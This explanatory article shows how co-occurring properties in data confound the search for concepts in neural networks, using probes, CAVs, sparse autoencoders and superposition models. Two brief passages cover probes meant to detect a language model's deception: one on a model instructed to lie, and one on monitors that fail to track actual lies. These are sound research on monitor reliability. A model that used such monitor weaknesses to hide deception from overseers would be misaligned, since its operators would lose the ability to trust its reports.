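# How co-occurrence in data confounds the search for concepts inside neural networks

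## What it means to locate a concept, and where co-occurrence enters

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. One of its standard tasks is to locate a concept, which means finding the part of the network's internal activity that represents a property people can name and label, such as "dog", "striped" or "past tense". Researchers mostly do this by running the network on examples that have the property and examples that lack it, then looking for differences in the internal activity. But properties seldom occur alone, and anything that regularly appears with dogs in the examples will also differ between the two groups.

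Suppose a network learned to name objects from photographs in which most dogs wear leashes, and a researcher wants to find the concept "dog" inside it. She runs fifty photographs with a dog and fifty without through the network, finds a pattern of activity that distinguishes the two sets, and labels it "dog". But the dogs in her photographs also wear leashes, so the pattern might represent the dog, the leash or some blend of the two, and her measurement could be the same in each case. This example is invented, but real training data contains similar pairings. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023), a study of how image classifiers reach their decisions, documents dogs with tennis balls, white wolves behind fences and cats in cartons among the training photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection used to train many classifiers.

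### How researchers search

At each layer, a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activation, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the points for dog photographs lie off to one side of the others, an arrow towards that side is a concept direction for "dog". To measure how much "dog" a new photograph contains, a researcher takes the dot product of its activation and the direction, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A high total counts as "dog present". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, treats the idea that concepts lie along directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

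Researchers usually find such a direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations to predict whether the concept is present. Its weights point along the direction. A concept activation vector, or CAV, is found in much the same way. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of a concept's examples from those of random examples, and took the vector perpendicular to the boundary as the CAV. They then checked whether a small step along the CAV raises the network's output for a class such as "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which it does.

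Other methods start from the network's activations and name the concept last. In neuron labelling, a researcher picks one neuron (one entry of the activation), collects the inputs that activate it most and names what they have in common. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, possibly because of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. To separate the overlapping features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that learns without labels to reconstruct each activation from a few active units out of many. They hope that each unit, called a latent, represents one feature, but someone still has to name it from the inputs that activate it.

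Steering changes activations instead of reading them. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs, or turns a latent up or down, and observes how the output changes.

The co-occurrence of dogs and leashes can confound all of these methods. A probe trained to detect dogs can rely on the leash. If the photographs that most strongly activate a neuron all show leashed dogs, one person will label it "dog" where another might have labelled it "leash". Steering with a "dog" direction also adds whatever else that direction encodes, which may include leashes.

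### Training data and probe data

It helps to distinguish two collections of photographs: the training data, which the network learned from, and the probe data, which people use afterwards to find, name or audit a concept in the trained network. Some papers call the probe data the auditing dataset. They also include the photographs used to train an SAE.

The pictures used to define a concept need not overlap with the network's training data. Kim and colleagues presented this as an advantage, since a user can define a concept with new pictures without changing the network, and they ran some experiments with as few as 30 images from a search engine. But new pictures can also introduce new coincidences. When they learned a direction for "CEO" and used it to sort photographs of stripes, the three best matches were pinstripes, which they connect with the ties or suits a CEO may wear. That link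 could have come from either the CEO pictures or the network's own training.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, isolated the effect of the probe data. They trained a network to classify photographs of skin lesions, none of which contained the outline of a microscope lens. They then pasted this artefact into the photographs they used for auditing, placing it more and more often on images of melanoma, until the correlation between lens and melanoma had risen from 0.30 to 0.94. Although the network did not change, the linear probe's score for the lens in the last two layers rose with the correlation, reaching as much as 12% of the total importance that the probe method assigned to nine artefacts and nine diagnoses. CAV scores stayed high but fluctuated. A network may react to an object it has never seen, but it cannot have learned that object as a sign of melanoma,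 so the rise in the probe's score came from the audit photographs.

Correlation can also enter through the training data alone. Suppose the researcher photographs as many dogs off the leash as on it. If dogs and leashes always appeared together in the training data, the network may have formed a single pattern for both, and improving her photographs will not change that.

The two collections usually come from similar sources and contain the same coincidences, which makes it hard to tell what produced the result. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) studied 148 kinds of object, including dogs, in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier trained on ImageNet. For each object, the researchers trained an ordinary probe on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. They then collected photographs that did not contain the object but that the probe accepted anyway, and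 trained a second probe to recognise those. Although the second probe was trained without any examples of the object, it detected the object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing. The two probes' directions were also similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For "car", images generated to activate the ordinary probe emphasised road and vegetation.

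The 74% may not be entirely due to scenery, because a photograph that a probe mistakes for a horse may show a cow, which shares real features with a horse. Even so, good accuracy is weak evidence that a probe has found its concept. The experiment also doesn't show whether the network learned to associate the car with the road during its training or the probe learned to do so afterwards.

### Three networks behind one "dog" direction

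The same question applies to the researcher's leashed-dog example. Her direction separates the two groups well, but at least three different arrangements inside the network would produce that separation.

The network may represent dogs and leashes along separate directions, while the researcher's probe blends them because leashes helped it sort her photographs. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that such blending can occur even when the network stores the two properties in separate coordinates and the concept's own coordinates would allow perfect accuracy. To detect it, the researcher needs photographs of leashes without dogs and dogs without leashes. If the probe's direction represents only dogs, adding a leash on a hook to a photograph should not change the reading; if the reading rises, the direction also partly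 represents leashes. Likewise, the same dog should score equally high with or without a leash. These comparisons work best with what *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes as minimal pairs, two inputs that differ in only one property. She can then refit the probe on photographs in which leashes are equally common with and without dogs. If the leash no longer affects the reading, her earlier photographs caused the blending, since the network has not changed.

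Alternatively, the network itself may store dog and leash together. The leash on the hook raises the reading here too, so that test alone cannot distinguish this network from the previous one. The second fitting can help, because even with balanced photographs the researcher finds no direction at this layer that responds to dogs and ignores leashes. This failure suggests that the concepts are stored together but doesn't prove it. Barez and colleagues point out that low probe accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. Another layer may also separate the two concepts. Storage can also be partly shared, with a separate direction for each concept and some overlap between them.

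The literature often uses the word "entangled" both when a network mixes two concepts and when only the measurement does. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call a concept activation vector (CAV) entangled when it also responds to a second concept, as when a vector labelled "striped" also encodes "red". Because this definition describes only the vector, it covers both cases, although fixing the first requires a different network and fixing the second requires only different photographs for computing the vector.

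A network may also encode dog and leash separately but use only one of them to decide that a picture shows a dog. Balanced photographs will yield a clean direction for each concept, and both will give accurate readings, but the researcher can't tell from these readings which direction the later layers use. She has to intervene by taking the activation of a leashed dog, removing the leash component, and running the rest of the network on the result, then doing the same with the dog component. If the network still outputs "dog" after the first removal but not after the second, it was relying on the dog component.

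Intervening with the original blended direction would not show which ingredient the network uses, because pushing along it could raise the output in any case. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran a test of this sort in ResNet-50. A small step along their "dog" directions raised the outputs for dog breeds about 70% of the time, while outputs for most other classes rose close to 50% of the time, as expected of an irrelevant direction. They conclude that their probes capture the concept to a non-trivial degree. That is a fair inference about dogs in general, but a direction whose effect came partly from leashes could pass the same test.

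### Encoded and used

A concept is encoded at a layer if a researcher can read it from the activations there, and it is used if changing it there changes the output. A concept can be encoded without being used, because activations can carry what Barez and colleagues describe as leftover information from earlier processing, which does not affect later computation.

Rane and colleagues compared two skin-lesion networks, one that had never seen the microscope lens during training and one that had learned to treat it as a sign of melanoma. By their own measure, which splits a layer's variation among the concepts, both networks encoded the lens in their early layers, since it was visible in the image. In the first network it faded out several layers before the end, while in the second it kept a large share right up to the output. Someone who probed only an early layer would have found the lens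 in both networks and could not have told which one treated it as a sign of melanoma.

Researchers test whether a model uses information by removing it and measuring the effect. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) calls an encoding functional if the model uses it to make predictions, and tests for this by choosing a task that requires the property, removing the supposed encoding and checking whether performance drops. Elazar and colleagues had introduced a removal test called amnesic probing in 2021. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the task. Their procedure includes a control that removes the same number of random directions, since damaging an activation may hurt the output regardless of what information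 is removed.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the parts of a direction that matter most to a probe can differ from the parts that matter most to the model's answer. The study used a probe that reads truth from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model answered "True" or "False" to factual statements under an instruction to deceive. Tiwari and colleagues broke the activations into SAE latents and ranked these twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and once by how strongly the model's answer reacted to it. The top 200 latents on each list had only 22 in common. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%.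 The larger effect of the shared latents is unsurprising, since they were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. The 6% result is more informative because it shows that most of the latents that aligned best with the probe had little effect on the answer, even though removing them shifted the probe's own reading more than removing the shared latents did.

Interventions can mislead too. If the output stays the same after a concept is removed, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, so Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that the information goes unused. Removal can also leave traces of the target concept or remove other concepts along with it. Removing other concepts is a greater risk when the concepts often occur together, since removing a direction that contains both dog and leash will remove some of each.

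### What a wrong location costs

An auditor can wrongly conclude that a network relies on a concept. In a network that estimates age from brain scans, a linear probe ranked sex among the most important concepts, but two independent checks by Rane and colleagues found no sign that the estimates depended on it. A monitor can respond to the wrong cue. The probes in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) had learned to distinguish deceptive instructions from honest ones, and they did not consistently rank a model's actual lies. An edit can also remove too much. Kumar and colleagues used probes to remove an unwanted concept from text classifiers, and the more closely that concept was correlated with useful features, the more of those features the procedure removed, until the classifiers performed at chance.

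## How a linear probe absorbs a co-occurring concept

A toy model with two concepts shows how a leash gets into a "dog" direction, and how much of it. Suppose the network keeps the concepts fully apart. One direction in activation space, u, represents dogs, and another, v, represents leashes. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. The activation for each photograph is then

activation = D·u + L·v + noise

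where D is 1 if the photograph contains a dog and 0 if it doesn't, and L does the same for leashes. The noise is random variation with variance s in every direction, unrelated to either concept. Since this network mixes nothing, any leash in the researcher's direction must come from her photographs. Say that 70% of her dog photographs contain a leash, and 5% of the others do.

### The difference of class means

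The simplest probe is the average activation on the dog photographs minus the average on the rest. This method is widely used. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), a study of how language models build up the directions that probes find, trained all its probes this way because the resulting directions have a stronger causal link to the model's output than those from logistic regression.

In the toy model the dog photographs average u + 0.70v and the others average 0.05v, since the noise averages out. Subtracting gives

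difference of means = u + [P(leash given dog) − P(leash given no dog)]·v = u + 0.65v

The cosine between this direction and the true dog direction is 1/√(1 + 0.65²), or 0.84. Even with a cosine this high, a leash on an empty hook raises the reading 65% as much as a dog does. Taking more photographs doesn't help, because the estimate converges on the tilted direction. The formula doesn't include the noise variance s, so the tilt is just as large in a network that encodes dogs very cleanly.

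The size of the leash term depends on the gap between the two leash rates. If 70% of her photographs contained a leash, with or without a dog, the term would vanish. Rane and colleagues call this problem by its statistical name, omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a variable, the coefficients of the included variables that correlate with it absorb its effect. The difference of means is a regression of the activations on the dog label with the leash label left out.

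### Fisher's discriminant

A classifier aims instead to sort the photographs with as few errors as possible. One such classifier, Fisher's linear discriminant, starts from the same difference of means but gives less weight to directions in which photographs of the same class vary a lot. It does this by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. In the toy model, u and v don't vary together within a class, so this means dividing each component by its within-class variance.

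Along u, photographs of the same class differ only by noise, so the variance is s. Along v there is also the leash itself, which some dogs wear and others don't. A yes-or-no property with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.21 among the dog photographs and 0.0475 among the others. With equal classes the average is 0.129. The weights are therefore

discriminant = (1/s)·u + [0.65/(s + 0.129)]·v

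and the leash weight divided by the dog weight is 0.65s/(s + 0.129).

| Probe | Noise variance s | Leash weight ÷ dog weight | Cosine with true dog direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's discriminant | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.999 |
| Fisher's discriminant | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Fisher's discriminant | 1 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Difference of means | any | 0.65 | 0.84 |

When the noise is low, the dog component is almost enough to identify a dog by itself. Adding the leash would mostly introduce errors, because 30% of the dogs don't wear one. As the noise grows, the dog component becomes less reliable and the leash becomes useful evidence, so the discriminant gives it more weight. With very high noise, the ratio of the leash weight to the dog weight approaches 0.65, and the discriminant points in nearly the same direction as the difference of means. Low noise thus keeps a discriminative probe from absorbing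 much of the leash, because such a probe takes into account the spread within each class, which the difference of means ignores.

This protection depends on how well the network encodes dogs. If it barely represents them, leashes are the best evidence left, and a probe for "dog" mostly detects leashes. Rane and colleagues saw this effect in simulated images for which they knew how important every concept was to the network. They tested each method on concepts that the networks did not depend on, and varied how strongly these correlated with concepts that did matter. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the irrelevant concepts rose 8- to 12-fold. Dogs and leashes correlate at 0.67 in the researcher's photographs.

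### Weights and patterns

The discriminative probe looks like the better choice in the toy model, where the noise is unusually benign, with the same strength in every direction and no correlation between directions. When noise is correlated, a classifier can give weight to features that have no connection with the concept.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained how a linear classifier of brain recordings can give a large weight to a sensor that carries none of the signal. Suppose one sensor picks up a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the best classifier gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1. Anyone who assumed that large weights show where the signal is would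 wrongly conclude that both sensors carry it. In another of their examples, the two classes differ only in the first channel, yet the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. This cancels noise the channels share, which raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the true label from 0.83, for the first channel alone, to 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter from a pattern. A filter is the set of weights that best extracts a signal from the data. A pattern describes how strongly each channel changes when the signal changes. For a single signal, multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the data gives the pattern, up to scale. Each entry of the product is the covariance between one channel and the classifier's output. In the two-channel example, this turns weights in the ratio 1 to 2 into a pattern of 1 and 0,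 which correctly assigns the signal to the first channel. Haufe and colleagues also simulated 64 channels in which the signal made up 10% of the recording and a distractor 60%. The patterns correlated with the true layout of the signal at 0.96 or more, while the raw weights of three versions of logistic regression reached only 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to concept activation vectors (CAVs) in *Navigating Neural Space*. An ordinary CAV consists of the weights of a classifier that predicts the label from the activations, so it is a filter. Their Pattern-CAV reverses the regression and predicts each entry of the activation from the label. They show that when the label is yes or no, the result is exactly the difference between the class means.

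To test this, they needed concepts whose true directions they could measure, so they pasted timestamps onto photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and generated synthetic birds with exchangeable parts. They found the true direction for each image by comparing its activations with and without the concept. In VGG16, an older image classifier, Pattern-CAVs were closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine (a common linear classifier) in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. As expected, the support vector machine's weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

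The gain carried over unevenly to a practical task. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks with a penalty for using the timestamp's direction, then measured what share of the evidence for each decision still lay on the timestamp. In VGG16, Pattern-CAVs reduced the share from 0.62 to 0.26, while the weights of four kinds of classifier reduced it only to between 0.54 and 0.60. In two other architectures, Pattern-CAVs reduced the share by only 0.02 and 0.03.

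For a co-occurring concept, however, the pattern is worse than the filter. A Pattern-CAV is a difference of means, so in the toy model its leash component is 0.65 whatever the noise. Converting a good filter into a pattern gives the same result. If the researcher takes Fisher's discriminant at s = 0.01, where the leash weight is a harmless 0.05, and multiplies it by the covariance matrix of her activations, she gets exactly u + 0.65v.

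This happens because the conversion was designed for a different problem. It removes what *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls suppressor variables, such as the heartbeat, which are unrelated to the label but help a classifier cancel noise. A leash is related to the label, so by definition it belongs in the pattern. Pahde and colleagues count the signals of other concepts as distractors along with true noise, but their proof that noise leaves the Pattern-CAV unchanged assumes that the noise is independent of the label. Their synthetic birds didn't test correlated concepts either, since every part except the one that defined the class varied at random. They leave separating correlated concepts to future work. Haufe and colleagues had already warned that a pattern will highlight any process that correlates with the one under study.

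In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) fitted Pattern-CAVs one at a time for 40 attributes of celebrity photographs. Attributes that often appear together, such as "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open", had very similar directions. To separate them, the researchers push the directions towards right angles to each other, which can reduce accuracy if the push is too strong.

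Neither estimator is reliable in general, because correlated noise distorts the filter and correlated concepts distort the pattern. The choice also depends on the intended use. A filter suits detecting whether a concept is present, while a pattern suits steering, where the researcher wants to reproduce the change that the concept makes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* follows this division, using the raw difference of means to trace what the model computes and a Fisher-style correction to measure the probe's accuracy.

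### A clean concept and a mixed probe

Fisher's discriminant gives the leash no weight when the noise is small enough. But Kumar and colleagues proved that a large family of probes can blend in a co-occurring concept, and their argument doesn't depend on noise.

Their result concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the closest examples. Support vector machines do this explicitly. Logistic regression does so in the long run under mild conditions, provided that a linear boundary can separate the two classes. The proof makes these assumptions:

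- The network is frozen, and it stores the concept and the correlated property in separate coordinates.
- The concept's own coordinates are enough for a linear classifier to label every training example correctly.
- The activations are centred on zero, so that the clean classifier needs no offset.
- Among the examples closest to the clean classifier's boundary, the correlated property also separates the two classes.

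Under these conditions the trained probe always gives some weight to the correlated property. The proof starts from the clean classifier and adds a small weight on that property. The examples closest to the boundary all move away from it, because their correlated property agrees with their label. Other examples may move towards the boundary, but they started farther away. The smallest distance to the boundary therefore grows, so a classifier trained to maximise the margin will use both properties.

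A case with four photographs makes this concrete. Give each one a dog coordinate and a leash coordinate, where +1 means a leash and −1 means none:

| Photograph | Dog coordinate | Leash coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A dog that is hard to recognise, on a leash | 1 | 1 |
| An obvious dog, no leash | 3 | −1 |
| A fox that looks like a dog, no leash | −1 | −1 |
| A leash on a hook | −3 | 1 |

A probe that uses only the dog coordinate classifies all four photographs correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both coordinates equally also classifies them all correctly, with a margin of √2, or about 1.41. No other linear probe has a larger margin, so training will produce a detector that gives leashes as much weight as dogs. Both probes are 100% accurate on these photographs, so comparing their accuracy won't reveal that one relies on leashes.

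The result in this example depends on the hardest cases. If the researcher adds one hard-to-recognise dog without a leash, at (1, −1), the mixed probe places it on the boundary and the clean probe is again the best. Kumar and colleagues show that when the concept occupies a single coordinate, their conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, so the probe stays clean if the correlated property fails to separate the closest examples. A probe trained on correlated data can therefore stay clean, but even a modest overall correlation can corrupt it if the few hardest examples happen to follow that correlation. The theorem's assumptions are restrictive, and real encoders rarely store concepts in separate coordinates. However, Kumar and colleagues also found that probes mixed the concept with the correlated property in text classifiers where they imposed none of these conditions.

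### Balancing the photographs

The obvious remedy is to remove the correlation from the probe data. Having equal numbers of photographs with and without the concept is not enough. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* used 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples for each concept, which rules out a bias from unequal classes but does nothing about other properties that differ between them. Suppose the researcher in the toy example has 1,000 photographs in each class:

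| | Leash | No leash |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 700 | 300 |
| No dog | 50 | 950 |

Her two classes are the same size, but the difference of means is still u + 0.65v. To remove the leash term, 0.65v, she needs leashes to be equally common in both classes. The difference of means then points along u, and so does Fisher's discriminant, which starts from that difference.

One way to balance the four cells is to keep the same number of photographs from each. The smallest cell has 50, so she would keep only 200 of her 2,000 photographs. Alternatively, she can keep them all and reweight them so that each cell counts equally. Each photograph of a leash without a dog then has a weight of 10, while each photograph with neither has a weight of about 0.53. Such uneven weights make the average noisier. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted photographs that would give the same precision.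 It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is about 620.

The 50 rare photographs account for most of that loss, which fits the warning in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) that the smaller class dominates the variance of a difference of means when the classes are very unequal. She can do better by relying on them less, since the leash rates have to match but don't have to be 50%. Kumar and colleagues get a clean reference probe by training only on examples in which the other label takes a single value. Here that would mean using only the photographs without a leash, 300 with a dog and 950 without, which leaves more information than equal cells do. In the toy model, the most efficient choice is to reweight both classes to a leash rate of about 17%, and regressing the activations on both labels gives the same result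 automatically.

The table compares these options in a layer with 2,048 dimensions and a noise variance of 0.01. The effective sample refers to photographs split equally between the classes.

| Method | Photographs used | Effective sample | Expected cosine with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.83 |
| Equal cells | 200 | 200 | 0.84 |
| Reweighting to equal cells | 2,000 | 620 | 0.94 |
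| Photographs without a leash only | 1,250 | 910 | 0.96 |
| Reweighting to a 17% leash rate | 2,000 | 1,100 | 0.96 |

Discarding 90% of the photographs to get equal cells barely improves the cosine, but it changes the direction of the error. Without a correction, the error lies along the leash direction, and the leash component is off by about 0.65. With equal cells, the error is spread randomly over 2,048 directions, and the leash component is typically off by about 0.014. So even this wasteful method fixes the problem if she is specifically worried about leashes.

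Small cells may also do less harm in practice than in this table. In the four models that *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* examined, a difference of means from eight items reached 97% of the alignment it would have had with unlimited data.

A more serious limit is that balancing works only for labelled properties. Leashed dogs also tend to appear with collars, pavements and human legs. Balancing dogs against leashes leaves dogs correlated with these other things, unless the correlation depends entirely on the leash. Each additional yes-or-no property doubles the number of cells, so balancing "dog" against ten others would require 2,048 cells, many of which would be empty.

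### When no photograph separates the two

An empty cell is fatal to both balancing and reweighting. Suppose every dog in the researcher's collection wears a leash and no leash appears without a dog. D and L are then always equal, and the model reduces to

activation = D·(u + v) + noise

The photographs contain information about the sum u + v but not about how it divides between u and v. A network that encodes only dogs or only leashes along that direction would produce the same activations. More photographs of the same kind would not distinguish these networks, which is why statisticians call the two effects unidentifiable.

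Low noise no longer helps either. Leashes no longer vary within a class, so the discriminant doesn't discount them and weights the dog and leash directions equally at every noise level. The protection from low noise weakens well before the overlap is complete. With leashes on 99% of dogs and in 1% of the other photographs, the leash weight at s = 0.01 is half the dog weight, compared with a twentieth in the original example. Balancing the four combinations of dog and leash would leave only 40 photographs.

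A statistical method can divide the shared part between the concepts, but a convention determines the division rather than the data, as Rane and colleagues say of their own variance decomposition.

### Matched pairs

The researcher needs new photographs. The most informative are minimal, or matched, pairs, which can also be used to test a probe. In her case, each pair shows the same scene with and without the dog, leaving the leash unchanged. Subtracting the activation without the dog from the one with it cancels the leash term and everything else the two pictures share, including unlabelled collars and pavements. Averaged over many pairs, the difference is u plus a little noise. Pairs also supply the missing combinations, so they work even when dogs and leashes co-occur perfectly in the original collection.

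In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds on 2,066 photographs in which every landbird appeared over land and every waterbird over water. The class labels gave the classifier no reason to rely on the bird rather than the background. To find the background's direction, they made pairs of images by placing each of 64 birds on both backgrounds, then averaged the differences in activation, without using the birds' class labels. When they penalised the classifier for relying on this direction, which they updated during training, accuracy in the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%. This is good evidence that the direction represented the background. Their general advice, which agrees with the toy model, is that the difference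 of means recovers the direction along which a concept changes the activations, provided other factors are controlled.

A template can serve the same purpose for text. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the direction along which language models represent declining to answer. Earlier work had compared prompts from separately collected datasets, so the direction it found could also reflect any other difference between the datasets. The new study used a language model to replace the phrase that causes abstention in each query with a slot, then filled the slot with a phrase that has the opposite effect, so the two versions of the query differ only in that phrase.

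The edit that creates each pair has to change only the concept. If the researcher erases dogs from her photographs with an image editor, every "no dog" picture also contains an erased patch, and the direction will partly represent traces of editing. The pairs also have to be varied, because pairs made only with terriers will give a direction for terriers rather than dogs in general. Kumar and colleagues, who recommend this approach as an alternative to removing concepts with probes, point out that its quality depends on how diverse the edited examples are and whether they cover every aspect of the concept.

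### What balanced data cannot undo

All of these remedies assume, as the toy model did, that the network has separate directions for dogs and leashes. Suppose instead that the two directions overlap, with a cosine of 0.5 between them. Perfectly balanced photographs still give the correct dog direction as the difference of means, but a leash now moves the reading along it half as far as a dog does. This happens because adding a dog and adding a leash change the activation in partly the same way, not because of an error in the data.

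A discriminative probe can still distinguish the two concepts despite the overlap. At s = 0.01, Fisher's discriminant fitted to the balanced photographs responds to a leash only 2.5% as much as to a dog, because it uses the part of the dog direction that doesn't overlap with the leash direction. As the overlap grows, that part shrinks and noise obscures it more easily.

If the two directions coincide completely, a dog and a leash change the activation in the same way, so every linear probe on that layer responds to both equally, however carefully the researcher chose her photographs. A matched pair that differs only in the dog gives the same direction as a pair that differs only in the leash. Comparing these directions lets her detect the merger but not reverse it. Haufe and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in brain research, where processes may be active together because the brain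 is organised that way or because the experimenter presented the stimuli together. They warn that researchers can't tell which explanation is right by analysing the recordings. The researcher with the photographs has an advantage, because she can present dogs and leashes separately and see whether the network responds differently.

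## How co-occurrence in training data shapes a network's representation

Whether a network stores two concepts along the same direction depends on how much room its layers have and on which concepts occurred together in its training data. Researchers have worked out much of this relationship in small models, where they know every feature in advance, and have checked parts of it in language models.

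### Overlap as noise

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* to show how superposition lets a layer store more features than it has dimensions. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, with fewer dimensions in the middle than there were features. A linear autoencoder kept the most important features, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. When the researchers passed the output through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the autoencoder stored extra features in overlapping directions, provided that each feature was rarely active.

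The simplest such arrangement puts two features at opposite ends of one axis. Suppose a dog moves the activation to +1 and a teapot moves it to −1. The reading for "dog" is the position on the axis, and the reading for "teapot" is the same number with its sign reversed. A dog therefore gives +1 for "dog" and −1 for "teapot", and the ReLU sets the −1 to 0. A picture with both lands on 0, so the network loses both. This does little harm if dogs and teapots seldom appear together.

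Elhage and colleagues use "interference" for the effect of one feature on another's reading, and they treat it as noise. Training keeps interference small by making the features' directions nearly perpendicular. A negative bias (a constant that lowers each reading) and the ReLU then remove much of what is left. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their results would generalise to real networks, and they worked mainly with features that occur independently of each other. Dogs and leashes often occur together, so opposite ends of an axis would be the worst place for them, because the two features would cancel out whenever both were present.

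### When overlap helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied what happens when features are correlated. In an autoencoder of the same kind, each feature i has a direction w_i and a value f_i, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The rebuilt value is

rebuilt f_i = ReLU( ‖w_i‖²·f_i + Σ (w_i·w_j)·f_j + b_i )

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term is the signal, the sum is the interference and b_i is the bias. If feature j has nothing to do with feature i, its contribution is an error. If the two usually occur together and their directions point the same way, j's contribution arrives mostly when i is present, and it pushes the reading towards the correct value. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

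Suppose a network trains on photographs in which dogs and leashes appear, together and separately, in the same proportions as in the researcher's 2,000, and has only one dimension for the two concepts. The best linear autoencoder then stores both along one direction and preserves 84% of the combined variation in the dog and leash labels. If the two were independent, it would preserve only about half. The rebuilt values are as follows.

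| Photograph | Share of training data | Rebuilt "dog" | Rebuilt "leash" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a leash | 35% | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| Dog, no leash | 15% | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Leash, no dog | 2.5% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Neither | 47.5% | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The common combinations come out nearly right, but the exceptions come out near one half, so a dog without a leash is almost indistinguishable from a leash without a dog. This merger is not a training failure, because training minimises the average error and the exceptions make up less than a fifth of the data.

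The same principle holds with more features and more dimensions, although the directions spread out instead of collapsing into one. If the correlations are so strong that the layer's m dimensions can describe all the variation in the data, a linear autoencoder's interference is exactly proportional to the signal. A feature whose direction has a squared length of 0.4 contributes 0.4 of its own reading, and the features that accompany it contribute the other 0.6.

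A tight bottleneck favours this solution because it leaves no room for separate directions. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, also favours it. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires each feature's direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. In the shared solution, they add up to only about the number of dimensions. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the sum is about 10,000 with ReLU filtering and 1,000 with the shared solution.

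Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features with correlations arranged in a ring, so that each feature occurred most often with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder reproduced the ring. With six to ten, it arranged the features in opposite pairs, as in the older picture. With 12, each feature got its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and the ring disappeared from the weights. The correlations in the data were the same throughout, so co-occurrence alone doesn't determine the geometry, and it matters most when the network has few dimensions relative to the number of features.

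### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

To test whether natural correlations have the same effect, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut it into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 frequent words appeared in each block, leaving out prepositions and words like "the". This gave about 1.6 million blocks for training and 180,000 for testing. They trained the autoencoder to compress each list of words and rebuild it.

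This design helps because the features are known. Each word's direction is a column of the weights, so the researchers could read it off without fitting a probe, whose data could have confounded the result. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that in an ordinary trained network, researchers first have to guess which properties of the input matter and then estimate their directions.

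When the middle layer had 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. The same circle appears in the raw word counts, because January appears in more blocks with February and December than with August. Words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with.

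"Christmas" also shows the interference. When it was the only word in the input, the autoencoder reconstructed it as 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" raised the value, and in 81% of the test blocks that contained "Christmas", the surrounding words brought it closer to 1. When such words appeared without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed most of the false reading. So the same word can be subject to both constructive interference and filtering. The effect was more extreme for "Beatles". The autoencoder explained over half of the word's variation in normal text but hardly responded to it on its own.

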